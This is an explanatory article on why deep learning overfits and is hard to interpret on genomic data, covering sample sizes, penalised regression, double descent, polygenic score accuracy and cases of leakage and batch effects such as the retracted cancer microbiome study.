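# Overfitting and interpretability limits of deep learning in genomics, and when classical statistical methods still outperform it

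## What do genomic datasets look like, and which methods are used on them?

Genomics is the study of an organism's complete DNA and how its cells use it. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have increasingly used deep learning, a form of machine learning in which a network of many layers learns its own intermediate features from data. These networks now predict disease risk from a person's DNA, survival from a tumour sample, how a cell responds to losing a gene, and the activity of a stretch of DNA from its sequence alone.

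A neural network with millions of adjustable weights can overfit, which means it fits noise in its training data and predicts less accurately on new data. It is also hard to interpret, because no single weight corresponds to a statement about biology. Classical methods, such as linear regression and its relatives, make simple, explicit assumptions, so they are less flexible but easier to interpret. On several genomic problems they still predict as well as deep learning or better, though not on DNA sequence.

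### DNA, genes and regulation

Human DNA is a sequence of about 3 billion chemical letters, each an A, C, G or T. More than 99 percent of it is the same in everyone, according to MedlinePlus' *Cells and DNA*, a primer from the US National Library of Medicine. The rest consists of genetic variants. The most common kind is the single nucleotide polymorphism (SNP), a position where some people carry one letter and some another. One person's genome has roughly 4 to 5 million SNPs, according to MedlinePlus' *What are single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs)?* Because people have two copies of most chromosomes, a dataset usually records each variant as 0, 1 or 2, the number of copies of the less common letter a person has.

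A gene is a stretch of DNA that often holds the instructions for a protein. To use a gene, the cell first copies it into RNA, and the amount of that RNA is the gene's expression. Humans have more than 20,000 genes, so measuring expression in one blood or tumour sample gives a row of about that many numbers.

Only about 1 percent of DNA codes for protein. Some of the rest controls when and where genes are active, including promoters, which sit just ahead of a gene, and enhancers, which can lie far away from it. Proteins attach to both, including transcription factors, which raise or lower a gene's expression. Humans have an estimated 1,600 transcription factors, many of which bind preferentially to a particular motif, a short DNA pattern. *Linking hierarchical classification of transcription factors* reports that motifs are usually 6 to 20 letters long. Researchers usually describe a motif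 with a position weight matrix. To build one, they line up known binding sites, count how often each letter occurs at each position, and turn the frequencies into weights. A new site's score is the sum of the weights of its letters, so the matrix is an additive model, in which each feature (each measured input) contributes its own effect to the total.

The catalogue of motifs has large gaps. In *An expanded codebook of human transcription factor DNA-binding specificity*, Jolma, Laverty and colleagues (2026) ran more than 4,000 experiments on 332 suspected or poorly characterised transcription factors and obtained motifs for 177. So when a network appears to have found a pattern in DNA, there may be no known motif to check it against.

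### Measuring single cells and switching genes down

Older expression measurements average over all the cells in a piece of tissue. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts RNA molecules in each cell, and Perturb-seq combines it with a perturbation, an experimental change to a chosen gene. *Behind the Data of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, by Roohani, Dobin and colleagues, describes a large recent example, which the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation, produced for a public prediction contest in 2025. The experiment used CRISPR interference, in which short guide RNAs direct a disabled cutting protein, fused to a repressor, to the promoter of the target gene. This silences the gene while leaving the DNA intact. A virus delivers the guides at a dose low enough that each infected cell should receive guides for only one gene. Sequencing then identifies the guides in each cell and measures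 how much RNA the cell has from each gene. The effect of the perturbation is the difference in RNA levels from cells whose guides target nothing.

The technique worked well in these data, with 83 percent of cells losing more than 80 percent of the target gene's expression. But such experiments are costly, and *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* calls combined perturbations prohibitively expensive to scale. With 20,000 genes there are about 200 million pairs, which is the main reason to predict outcomes with a model instead.

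### Linkage disequilibrium and heritability

Variants near one another on a chromosome tend to pass from parent to child together. The resulting correlation is called linkage disequilibrium (LD). *Windfalls and pitfalls* defines two variants as being in LD when the frequency of chromosomes carrying both letters A and B differs from the product of the letters' separate frequencies, p(AB) ≠ p(A) × p(B). If each letter had a frequency of 30 percent, they would occur together by chance on 9 percent of chromosomes, so a figure of 25 percent would mean strong LD.

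A variant with no biological effect can therefore predict a trait if it tends to be inherited with a variant that has one. This hardly matters for prediction when the new people come from the same population, but it does when they come from a different one. Polygenic scores, which are weighted sums of a person's variants, predict far less well outside the European samples that supplied their weights, and *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* gives differences in LD as part of the reason. LD also means that a large weight on a variant, in any kind of model, is weak evidence that the variant affects the trait.

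Heritability limits how well DNA can predict a trait. NDSU's *Introduction to Quantitative Genetics* defines broad-sense heritability, H², as the share of a trait's variance that comes from all genetic differences, and narrow-sense heritability, h², as the share that comes from additive effects alone. Both measures describe populations. MedlinePlus explains that a heritability of 0.7 means genetic differences account for 70 percent of the variation in a trait across a population, not that genes cause 70 percent of the trait in any one person.

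The most precise recent estimates come from Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*. They analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 people and estimated the share of variance in 34 traits and diseases explained by the additive effects of about 40 million variants. This share ranged from 0.075 for number of children to 0.709 for height, with a mean of 0.284. For an average trait, even a perfect additive score would leave more than 70 percent of the variance unexplained. A network could in principle exceed this limit by capturing epistasis, in which the effect of one variant depends on another, but only by as much as H² exceeds h².

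### What counts as a sample

A sample is one independent example of whatever a model has to predict, and published dataset sizes often count something else.

In a trait study, each sample is a person. *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants* (Carss, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest collections and reports about 1.5 billion variants, roughly 3,000 times the number of participants. Most of these variants are extremely rare, and analysts usually discard them. A typical analysis, in *Analytical and computational solution for the estimation of SNP-heritability*, kept 525,460 variants in 292,223 people. Wainschtein and colleagues set aside more than 100,000 of the 452,618 people available to them because relatives are not fully independent samples.

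Adding features to a genomic dataset helps much less than adding people. Gaynor, Joseph and colleagues (2024), in *Yield of genetic association signals from genomes, exomes and imputation*, searched for variants associated with 100 traits in 149,195 people. Whole-genome sequencing found about five times as many variants as a cheaper combination of methods, but only 1 percent more associations. When they tripled the number of people, the associations found with the cheaper methods rose from 3,506 to 15,329. Finding associations is a different task from predicting traits, but both depend on estimating small effects from noisy data.

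Patient cohorts are about a thousand times smaller. *KGroups* (Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan, 2026) uses 14 public biological datasets that researchers have long used to compare methods, many of them containing expression measurements from cancers. The datasets have 50 to 203 samples and 325 to 22,283 features. The dataset with the most features has only 85 samples, a ratio of 262 features to one sample.

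The gap between a dataset's reported size and its effective sample size is largest in perturbation studies. The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge data contain about 300,000 cells but only 300 perturbed genes, with around 1,000 cells for each. A model in the Challenge had to predict the effect of silencing a gene that was not silenced in its training data, so each training example was a gene, and Roohani and colleagues assigned 150 genes to training. Averaging over the 1,000 or so cells for each gene reduces the random error of the measured effect by a factor of about 30 (the square root of 1,000), but it does not add training examples.

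What counts as one example also depends on the question. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) requires entrants to make predictions for six cell lines in which they have seen no perturbations. For that task, each new cell line is also a new example, and there are six to test on, no matter how many genes the institute perturbed in each.

Models of DNA sequence have the most samples, because one genome supplies millions of stretches. *Leveraging human-trained neural networks for cross-species chromatin regulation annotations* divides the human genome into 200-letter bins and labels each by whether the protein CTCF binds there, which gives 77,949 positive bins and 15,323,421 negative ones. Neighbouring stretches can overlap or resemble each other, so the count of bins somewhat overstates the number of independent examples. Tasks about whole genes have far fewer samples, since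 there are only about 20,000 genes.

### The two families of methods

The classical methods start from a prediction of the form b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, with one weight b for each feature x. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared error on the training data, but it has no unique answer when there are more features than samples. Penalised regression adds a penalty for large weights. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks all the weights towards zero. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the analyst chooses it by testing several values. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights instead, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so selects features. The elastic net mixes the two penalties. GBLUP (genomic best linear unbiased prediction), a standard method in plant and animal breeding, is a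 mixed model that treats each individual's genetic value as random and assumes that two individuals' values are correlated in proportion to their genetic similarity across all variants. It gives the same predictions as a ridge regression in which the heritability of the trait fixes the penalty. For survival, Cox regression models the hazard, which is the momentary risk of death among those still alive, as a baseline risk that changes over time multiplied by the exponential of a weighted sum of features. It can use data from patients who were still alive when the study ended, and it accepts the same penalties.

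Deep learning methods replace the single sum with layers of sums. Each unit in a neural network adds up its inputs with adjustable weights and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The next layer takes the results as its inputs. Stacked layers can represent epistasis without anyone listing the pairs of variants in advance. In a fully connected network, every unit receives every output of the layer before, so a first layer of 1,000 units with 525,460 variants as input already has about 525 million weights. A convolutional network slides a small filter along the DNA and reuses the same weights at every position, so a filter in the first layer can work much like a position weight matrix. In a transformer, each position combines information from all the others in proportions that the network computes from the input, which makes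 it well suited to modelling enhancers far from their genes. AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model, joins convolutional layers to a transformer. It is a sequence-to-function model, meaning that it predicts measured activity from DNA. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* describes an input of 1 million letters and an output of 5,930 kinds of human measurement along them. A foundation model is a large network that developers first train on broad unlabelled data, for instance by hiding some values and training it to predict them, and then adapt to a specific task. Unlabelled data on cells are plentiful. *Virtual cells* lists one collection, scBaseCount, with more than 502 million cells from 27 organisms.

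### Measuring accuracy

Careful researchers divide their samples into three parts. They fit the model's weights on the training data, then use the validation data to choose between versions of the model, such as those with different values of λ or numbers of layers. They use the held-out data only to measure the accuracy of the chosen model. The Virtual Cell Challenge split its 300 genes into 150 for training, 50 for validation and 100 held out. With very few samples, many researchers use cross-validation instead. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each part.

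The separation fails if information about the held-out data reaches the model before the test, which is called leakage. This can easily happen by accident with DNA. *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes* lengthened the DNA intervals of an earlier model, Basenji2, from 131,072 letters to 196,608, the length used by a later model, Enformer. It dropped the training intervals that then overlapped test intervals, which left 11,429 genes for training, 1,057 for validation and 1,398 for testing.

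For a quantity such as height, the usual measure is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the mean, and negative for predictions worse than that, which can happen on held-out data. Correlation measures only whether predictions and outcomes rise and fall together, so a model whose predictions are all double the true values can have a correlation of 1 but a poor R². Genetics papers often report the squared correlation as R², which hides such errors of scale.

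The common measure for yes-or-no outcomes is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The motifs from Jolma and colleagues reached a median AUC of 0.71 when used to separate binding sites in one human cell line from random sequence. Survival studies use a similar measure, the concordance index, which is the share of comparable patient pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died first.

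AUC can still make a model look better than it is when positives are rare. In the CTCF data, answering "no" every time is right for 99.5 percent of bins, and its AUC is appropriately low at 0.5. But a model that finds 90 percent of the true sites and wrongly flags just 1 percent of the other bins would have an AUC of at least 0.89, even though it would flag some 153,000 false sites along with some 70,000 real ones. Any of these scores should also be compared with the score of a baseline, a simple prediction rule that a complex model has to beat to be worth using. For perturbations, one such rule is to predict the average response for every gene.

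Three questions remain. Why do models that fit their training samples closely fail on new ones, and how do researchers miss this failure? What do attributions, which score how much each letter or gene contributed to a prediction, show about what a network has learned? On which of these problems does a penalised regression, or even an average, still predict better than a deep network?

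## Why do few samples and many features cause overfitting?

Suppose a researcher measures 20,000 genes in 100 patients, and none of the genes has anything to do with the outcome. Every true correlation is zero, but correlations computed from 100 patients scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1. About 1,000 genes will pass a significance test at the 5 percent level, and the strongest will typically have a correlation of about 0.4 with the outcome. A score that adds up the ten strongest genes, counting a gene negatively if its correlation is negative, would reach about 0.77. In new patients its expected correlation is zero. (If the researcher picked the ten genes using the held-out patients too, the score would also look good in the test, which is a form of leakage.)

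The number of samples affects the largest chance correlation much more than the number of features does. Going from 20,000 features to a million raises it only from about 0.4 to 0.47, while going from 100 patients to 10,000 lowers it from about 0.4 to 0.04.

Regression can fit chance patterns even more closely. In an ordinary regression on 100 samples, each irrelevant feature explains, on average, 1/99 of the variance in the training data. So 50 irrelevant features give a training R² of about 0.5, and 99 give a perfect 1. With more features than that, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the training data exactly, which statisticians call interpolation. A common choice is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. Shuffling the outcomes between patients would leave the fit just as exact. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*,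 Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) describe an earlier experiment in which standard deep networks also fitted entirely random labels.

As features are added, the error of such a fit on new samples can rise and then fall. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (Ullah and Welsh, 2024) gives exact formulas for this error when the features are independent. If the outcome is pure noise and there are 100 training samples, the expected squared error is about twice that of guessing the mean with 50 features, and 11 times that of guessing the mean with 90. With 20,000 features, it is only 0.5% higher than that of guessing the mean, because the minimum-norm solution spreads its weights so thinly that every prediction is close to the mean.

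### Bias, variance and penalties

The expected squared error of a prediction for a new sample has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + σ²

If the study were repeated many times, each time with 100 different patients, the variance would be how much the prediction for one new patient changes between repetitions. The bias would be the gap between the average of those predictions and the best possible one. The last part, σ², is noise in the outcome that no model can predict. A more flexible model usually has less bias because it can represent more patterns, but more variance because it has more weights to estimate from the same data. For ordinary regression on n samples and p independent features, the variance is σ²p/(n − 1 − p), which grows slowly at first and then rapidly as p approaches n.

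Penalised regression accepts some bias in exchange for less variance. With ŷ for the prediction and b for the weights, the two basic methods work as follows:

- Ridge minimises (1/n) Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σbⱼ²
- The lasso minimises (1/n) Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σ|bⱼ|

When the features are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, ridge divides every unpenalised weight by 1 + λ. The lasso moves each unpenalised weight towards zero by λ/2, and sets it to exactly zero if that would take it past zero.

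Suppose a gene has a true weight of 0.05, and data from 100 patients give an estimate with a standard error of 0.1. Without a penalty, the estimate has no bias and an expected squared error of 0.01. Ridge with λ = 4, the best penalty in this case, keeps only a fifth of the estimate. This reduces the variance to 0.0004 but adds a squared bias of 0.0016, for a total error of 0.002, a fifth of the unpenalised error. Ignoring the gene would give an error of 0.0025, so with 100 patients even the best penalty is only slightly better than leaving the gene out. With 10,000 patients, the standard error falls to 0.01 and the best λ to 0.04.

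Each penalty amounts to a prior assumption about the effects. Ridge is the best choice if the true weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, so that many features have small effects. The lasso works well when a few features matter and most have no effect. When several variants are in strong LD, ridge shares the weight among them, while the lasso tends to keep one, often arbitrarily, and drop the others. The analyst can choose λ by cross-validation, which Hastie and colleagues show does as well as the ideal choice for ridge regression on large datasets.

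Neural networks have their own versions of these methods. Weight decay is the ridge penalty applied to a network's weights. Early stopping ends training when the validation error starts to rise. Training usually starts from small weights and changes them gradually, so stopping early keeps them small. For linear models, the result is close to ridge regression. Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step, so the network can't rely on any one of them. Dropout works best when many features carry overlapping evidence.

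Architecture can encode a much more specific assumption. A fully connected unit that reads 1,000 letters of DNA needs 4,000 weights, one for each possible letter at each position. A convolutional filter 20 letters wide needs only 80, because it reuses the same weights at every position. This works well for DNA sequence, where a motif can be assumed to look the same wherever it occurs, but a gene expression table has no comparable structure because the order of its columns is arbitrary.

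### Why do networks with more weights than samples often work?

Networks with millions of weights often predict well when trained on only a few thousand samples, even after fitting those samples exactly. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, described a pattern they named double descent. As a model gets larger, its error on new data first falls and then rises, in line with the bias-variance trade-off. The error peaks at the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly. It then falls again, often below its earlier minimum.

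In one experiment, Belkin and colleagues used 10,000 images of handwritten digits to train a simple two-layer network whose first layer computed features with fixed random weights. With 10,000 features, the network fitted the training images but performed very poorly on new ones. With many more features, it was more accurate on new images than any of the smaller versions. They propose that a larger model has more ways to fit the data exactly, including smoother ones with smaller weights, and that training tends to find those. In a toy example with 10 data points, raising the number of random features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the overall size of the weights from about 695 to 159.

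In linear regression, this second descent is essentially an unintended form of ridge regression. Ullah and Welsh show that adding many irrelevant features to a minimum-norm fit shrinks the weights of the relevant ones, much as a ridge penalty would, and that every extra feature makes the penalty stronger. The amount of shrinkage therefore depends on the number of irrelevant features, and nothing guarantees that it is the right amount. As more irrelevant features are added, all the weights shrink to zero and the error returns to that of predicting the mean.

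Hastie and colleagues calculated the error for independent features of equal variance. Let s² be the variance in the outcome that the features explain. When p is larger than n, the error of the minimum-norm fit, over and above the unavoidable noise, approaches

s²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n)

With 100 samples and 20,000 features, the interpolating fit misses 99.5 percent of the signal, and fitting the noise adds only half a percent of σ² to the prediction error. Under these assumptions, an interpolating fit can beat guessing the mean only if s² is greater than σ², that is, if the features explain more than half of the variance in the outcome. For the 34 traits that Wainschtein and colleagues studied, that share averaged 0.284. A well-tuned ridge regression is more accurate than interpolation here, whatever the ratio of features to samples.

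The result can reverse if the features are correlated. Suppose 20,000 genes are all noisy readings of a few hidden factors, such as the mix of cell types in a tumour, and the outcome depends on those factors. Each additional gene then helps to estimate the factors. In a model like this, Hastie and colleagues found that the error can keep falling as the number of features grows, and that the best ridge penalty shrinks towards zero.

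The precise conditions for linear regression come from Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*. Overfitting is benign when a model fits all the noise in its training data and still predicts almost as well as possible. Bartlett and colleagues describe a dataset by its principal directions, which are uncorrelated combinations of the features, and by the variances v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … along them. Benign overfitting has two main requirements:

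- The total variance divided by the largest one, (Σvᵢ)/v₁, has to be small compared with n. Otherwise the fit can lose the signal.
- Beyond a small number of leading directions, there have to be many more than n directions of low variance. The noise can then spread over directions that hardly affect predictions.

Twenty thousand independent features easily meet the requirement about noise. But their total variance is 20,000 times the largest variance of any single feature. With 100 samples, that ratio is 200 times the number of samples, so the signal disappears.

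A model may overfit even when the data contain one very strong predictive direction. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, analyse an idealised dataset in which one direction with a variance of 100 determines the outcome without noise, and 50,000 others with a variance of 1 are irrelevant. With 500 samples, the interpolating fit has a test error of about 0.25, where always predicting zero would give 1. The best linear combination of the training samples reaches the same error with about 15 samples. This second predictor fits its training data very badly because it has to overshoot the training outcomes to give the important direction enough weight.

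### Do genomic data meet these conditions?

In genotype data, most traits don't closely follow the leading directions of variation. Those directions tend to reflect ancestry and long stretches of linkage disequilibrium, while the effects on most traits are scattered over the whole genome. Expression data are better suited to interpolation, because the expression of genes rises and falls in groups, and an outcome such as tumour type may follow the largest groups. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, found real datasets with far more features than samples on which a ridge penalty gave no improvement over the minimum-norm fit. Interpolation is therefore sometimes fine, but it is risky to assume so without trying a penalty.

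Few studies have tested directly for double descent in genomic data. Ullah and Welsh predicted grain length in rice from up to 1,867 markers on one chromosome. They trained on 300 plants and tested on 32, using 100 random splits. As they added markers in order along the chromosome, they saw double descent, with the lowest error past the interpolation threshold. However, the error dropped noticeably just after marker 800, when they added a variant already known to affect grain length, so part of the improvement came from including that variant.

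*Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning* (Comesaña Cimadevila, 2025) used decision trees to predict drug resistance from 500 tuberculosis genomes. A single tree overfitted in the classical way, with squared error falling from 0.137 with 2 leaves to 0.107 with 20, then rising to 0.194 with 500. Double descent appeared only when the model grew first by adding leaves and then by averaging more trees, which reduces variance. This is weak evidence about data with few samples and many features, because each row was one variant in one genome and had only four features.

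Noise in the outcome also affects overfitting. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* found in simulations that, after long training, larger networks did better when the labels had little noise and smaller networks did better when the labels were very noisy. Most traits and clinical outcomes are noisy in this sense, since the measured features leave most of their variance unexplained.

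None of this proves that a deep network must fail on genomic data. Hastie and colleagues point out that the linear results describe a network only while training barely changes its weights. A network that learns its own features could in principle combine a scattered signal into a few strong directions, but it would have to learn those features from the same few samples or from other data.

### How many samples does a linear score need?

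For polygenic scores, a simple formula gives the expected accuracy. Daetwyler, Villanueva and Woolliams (2008), in *Accuracy of Predicting the Genetic Risk of Disease Using a Genome-Wide Approach*, derived it for N people, a trait with heritability h² and M independent positions in the genome:

r = √(Nh² / (Nh² + M))

Here r is the correlation between a person's predicted and true genetic value. The derivation assumes that each position accounts for h²/M of the trait's variance. An estimate of its effect from N people has an error variance of about 1/N. The true effects therefore make up (h²/M) / (h²/M + 1/N) of the variance in the estimates, which simplifies to Nh²/(Nh² + M), and r is the square root of this fraction. The best ridge penalty keeps the same fraction, which is a fifth in the example of the gene measured in 100 patients.

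Real variants are correlated, so later work defines M as the effective number of independent genome segments. The table uses h² = 0.5 and M = 60,000, an illustrative value for humans. The last column is r²h², the share of variance in the trait itself that the score would predict.

| People (N) | Accuracy (r) | Trait variance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.04% |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 3.8% |
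| 100,000 | 0.67 | 23% |
| 500,000 | 0.90 | 40% |

The formula assumes that effects are additive and that the new people come from the same population, and Daetwyler and colleagues regard it as an upper bound. It closely matched their simulations. For example, with 400 people, 20,000 positions and a heritability of 0.5, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.100, and the simulated accuracy was 0.097. According to *Novel Genetic Analysis for Case-Control Genome-Wide Association Studies*, it can underestimate accuracy in studies that recruit equal numbers of patients and healthy people, especially for rare diseases.

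M depends on how people or plants are related, and can be far smaller than the number of variants. *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection* considers maize lines bred from a single cross, which inherit long stretches of chromosome intact. The number of independent segments is then the number of chromosomes plus the expected number of crossovers, or about 28. With h² = 0.5, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.80 from just 100 plants. The raw ratio of features to samples can therefore mislead. Even if two studies measure the same number of variants, 100 samples are plenty for a maize cross but far too few for a human trait with thousands of small effects.

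Measuring more variants helps less as their number grows. According to *Estimation of genomic prediction accuracy from reference populations*, m markers capture a share m/(m + M) of the genetic variance. With the 525,460 variants of a typical UK Biobank analysis and M = 60,000, that share is already 0.90.

### When does a flexible model overtake a simple one?

A simple model has a bias that more data can't remove, while a flexible model's error comes mainly from variance, which falls as the number of samples grows. So the simple model should predict better on small datasets and the flexible one on large datasets, as long as the trait depends on something only the flexible model can represent. But the flexible model may need a very large dataset to do better. For example, sixty thousand segments form about 1.8 billion pairs. Suppose epistasis between pairs explained 10 percent of a trait's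 variance, spread evenly over all of them. The Daetwyler formula with M = 1.8 billion gives an accuracy of roughly 0.005 for that component, even with 500,000 people. A network could do much better only if the epistasis involved relatively few pairs or followed a pattern it could learn.

Thompson (2026), in *How Much Data is Enough?*, tries to make the crossover argument quantitative with what the paper calls a zeta law of discoverability. It considers patients and controls whose features follow normal distributions with the same correlations. The separation between the groups is a sum over modes, meaning patterns of features that vary together:

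Δ² = Σ αₖ²/vₖ

Here αₖ is the difference between the group averages along mode k, and vₖ is the variance along it. The best linear classifier then has an AUC of Φ(Δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With N samples, an analyst can reliably estimate only the first K modes. If vₖ is proportional to k^(−γ), where γ now measures how steeply the variance falls, then K is proportional to N^(1/(2(γ+1))). If αₖ²/vₖ is proportional to k^(−β), the usable signal is proportional to 1 + 2^(−β) + … + K^(−β), the first K terms of the series for the Riemann zeta function.

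With γ = 1, K grows only as the fourth root of N. In Thompson's worked example, going from 10,000 to 100,000 samples raises K from 10 to 18. The AUC rises from 0.887 to 0.907 if β = 1, and only from 0.811 to 0.814 if β = 2, because most of the signal is then in the first few modes. (The AUCs for β = 2 are lower because the example gives the first mode the same strength in both cases, which leaves less signal in total.)

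These formulas describe a linear classifier on a fixed set of modes, so they don't by themselves imply a crossover. Thompson also assumes that richer models concentrate the signal into fewer modes but need more data to do so reliably. The formulas have no term for the data needed to learn those modes. The paper's crossover graph shows an expected order, from linear classifiers through the elastic net to deep networks, but it contains no data, and the paper leaves testing to future work. The power laws are also assumptions, and in places the paper makes K grow as N^(1/β) instead. For β = 2 and 10,000 samples, that would give 100 usable modes rather than 10. The zeta law reasonably explains why a crossover might happen, but it can't yet predict the sample size at which it will.

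An analyst can look for a crossover directly by drawing a learning curve, which Thompson also recommends. The analyst trains each model on increasingly large subsets of the data and plots its accuracy on held-out samples. If the network starts behind but improves faster than the linear model, more data may well reverse the order. If the gap stays the same from 1,000 samples to 100,000, there is little reason to expect a reversal.

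## How do genomic studies come to report accuracy that does not hold up?

Accuracy measured on held-out samples, including the accuracy plotted in a learning curve, will be too high if those samples influence training or resemble the training samples more than future ones will. This happens with classical methods as well as deep learning, and the best-known early cases in genomics involved linear classifiers. But the error is usually larger for flexible models, because they can memorise individual samples and learn complicated cues, so a flawed test tends to favour them.

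### Choosing features before cross-validation

Around 2000, researchers began classifying tumours with microarrays, chips that measure the expression of thousands of genes at once. Some reported few or no errors using just two or three genes. *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) showed that these error rates were too low because the researchers had chosen the genes using all of their samples, including the ones they later tested on.

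Random labels show the problem most clearly. Suppose a researcher measures 6,000 genes in 20 people and calls 10 of them "ill" and 10 "healthy" at random. No classifier can be right more than half the time on new people. The flawed procedure goes like this:

1. Rank the genes by how much they differ between the two groups, using all 20 people, and keep the top ten. (The strongest will typically have a chance correlation of about 0.75 with the labels.)
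2. Set one person aside and fit a classifier to the other 19, using only those ten genes.
3. Predict the label of the person set aside, then repeat steps 2 and 3 until everyone has had a turn.

The mistake is in step 1, which ranks the genes using all 20 people, including the one later set aside. A gene reached the top ten partly because its level in that person happened to match their random label, so the classifier usually predicts that label correctly. To fix this, each round must set the person aside first and rank the genes again using only the other 19. The rounds will then choose somewhat different genes, which is fine because cross-validation measures the accuracy of the whole procedure, not of one particular list.

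Simon, Radmacher and colleagues (2003) simulated this situation in *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data*, and Simon (2003) gives the results in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*. Without cross-validation, 98.2 percent of the simulated datasets gave zero errors. Cross-validating only after choosing the genes hardly helped, since 90.2 percent still gave zero errors. Repeating the gene selection in every round gave a median of 11 errors out of 20, about what guessing would give. The number of errors ranged from 0 to 20, so with 20 samples, even correct cross-validation can give an estimate that is far off.

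Ambroise and McLachlan found the same bias in two widely used datasets, one with 62 colon samples and 2,000 genes and the other with 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 genes. They also shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times, so that there was nothing to learn. Simon adds an example from a breast cancer study, with figures for the 44 patients who remained disease-free for five years.

| Data | Error, genes chosen using all samples | Error, selection repeated in each round |
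|---|---|---|
| Colon | 6.5% | about 15% |
| Leukaemia | 0% | about 5% |
| Colon, shuffled labels | about 10% with 8 genes, near 0% with 128 | 40–45% |
| Breast cancer | 27% | 41% |

The breast cancer researchers calculated both figures, but they reported the 41 percent only in supplementary results on a website, and the lower figure received more attention.

When Ambroise and McLachlan measured the error correctly, they found that choosing genes didn't make the classifiers noticeably more accurate on the colon and leukaemia data. As they removed genes, the error of a support vector machine (here a linear classifier) stayed about the same until about 64 were left, and then rose. A short list of genes may still be useful because it is cheaper to measure.

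The mistake persisted long after these papers. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques*, from 2006, cites nine publications that contained it. It also describes a milder form, in which researchers rank the genes using only the training data but use the remaining samples to choose the best set of genes. The chosen set's score is then too high, because those samples were used to choose it.

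### Batch effects and the tumour microbiome

Laboratories process samples in batches. Samples from one batch tend to resemble each other, since they share the same machine, chemicals and staff. If each batch has a similar mix of outcomes, the resemblance mostly adds noise. But if a hospital processed its cancer samples in March and its healthy samples in June, a model can separate them by month without learning anything about cancer. Cross-validation won't reveal this, because the training and test folds both contain samples from both months.

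The most prominent recent case of trouble with batch effects began with an attempt to remove them. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) searched for traces of microbes in 18,116 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive of tumour data. The paper, published in *Nature*, reported that most major types of cancer had a distinctive mix of microbes, detectable even in blood, and that most of its classifiers were 95 to 100 percent accurate.

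Sequencing machines produce reads, which are short fragments of DNA or RNA sequence. Poore and colleagues took the reads that had not matched the human genome and compared them with a database of about 60,000 microbial genomes. They counted the reads for each genus of microbe, then adjusted the counts with Voom-SNM, a procedure meant to remove batch effects. They trained their classifiers on the adjusted counts.

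Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, found errors in both the counting and the adjustment. Many of the "microbial" reads were human, because the original search had left more than a million human reads in an average sample and the database included draft bacterial genomes that contained mislabelled human DNA. In bladder cancer samples, Poore and colleagues had counted an average of 560,000 reads from *Streptococcus*, whereas Gihawi and colleagues found 36 using a cleaner database that included the human genome.

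Before the adjustment, no sample of adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare cancer of the adrenal gland, had any reads from a virus called *Hepandensovirus*, and only one of all 17,625 samples in the reanalysed dataset did. After it, 71 of the 79 adrenocortical samples had exactly the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 samples of other types had a value that low. The virus became the most important feature for recognising this cancer. Steven Salzberg, who led the reanalysis, told Retraction Watch, in *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024), that it is a shrimp virus and doesn't exist in humans.

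Gihawi and colleagues then tested whether the adjustment alone could produce accurate classifiers. They selected samples and genera for which every raw count was zero, so the raw data contained no information. They replaced the zeros with the adjusted values for the same entries and ran the original code on 12,803 tumours and 66 genera. The 32 classifiers, one for each cancer type, recognised a median of 94 percent of tumours of the target type (sensitivity) and correctly rejected a median of 90 percent of the others (specificity). Fourteen of them had an AUC at least as high as that of the published versions.

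They could not say exactly where the adjustment went wrong, but suggested that it might have used the cancer labels. The original team denied this in its reply, *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024), saying that the procedure had never received the cancer type. But a correction can create a tag without the labels. If it shifts the zeros from each sequencing centre by a different amount, and most samples of a cancer type come from one or two centres, the shifted zeros will help to identify the type.

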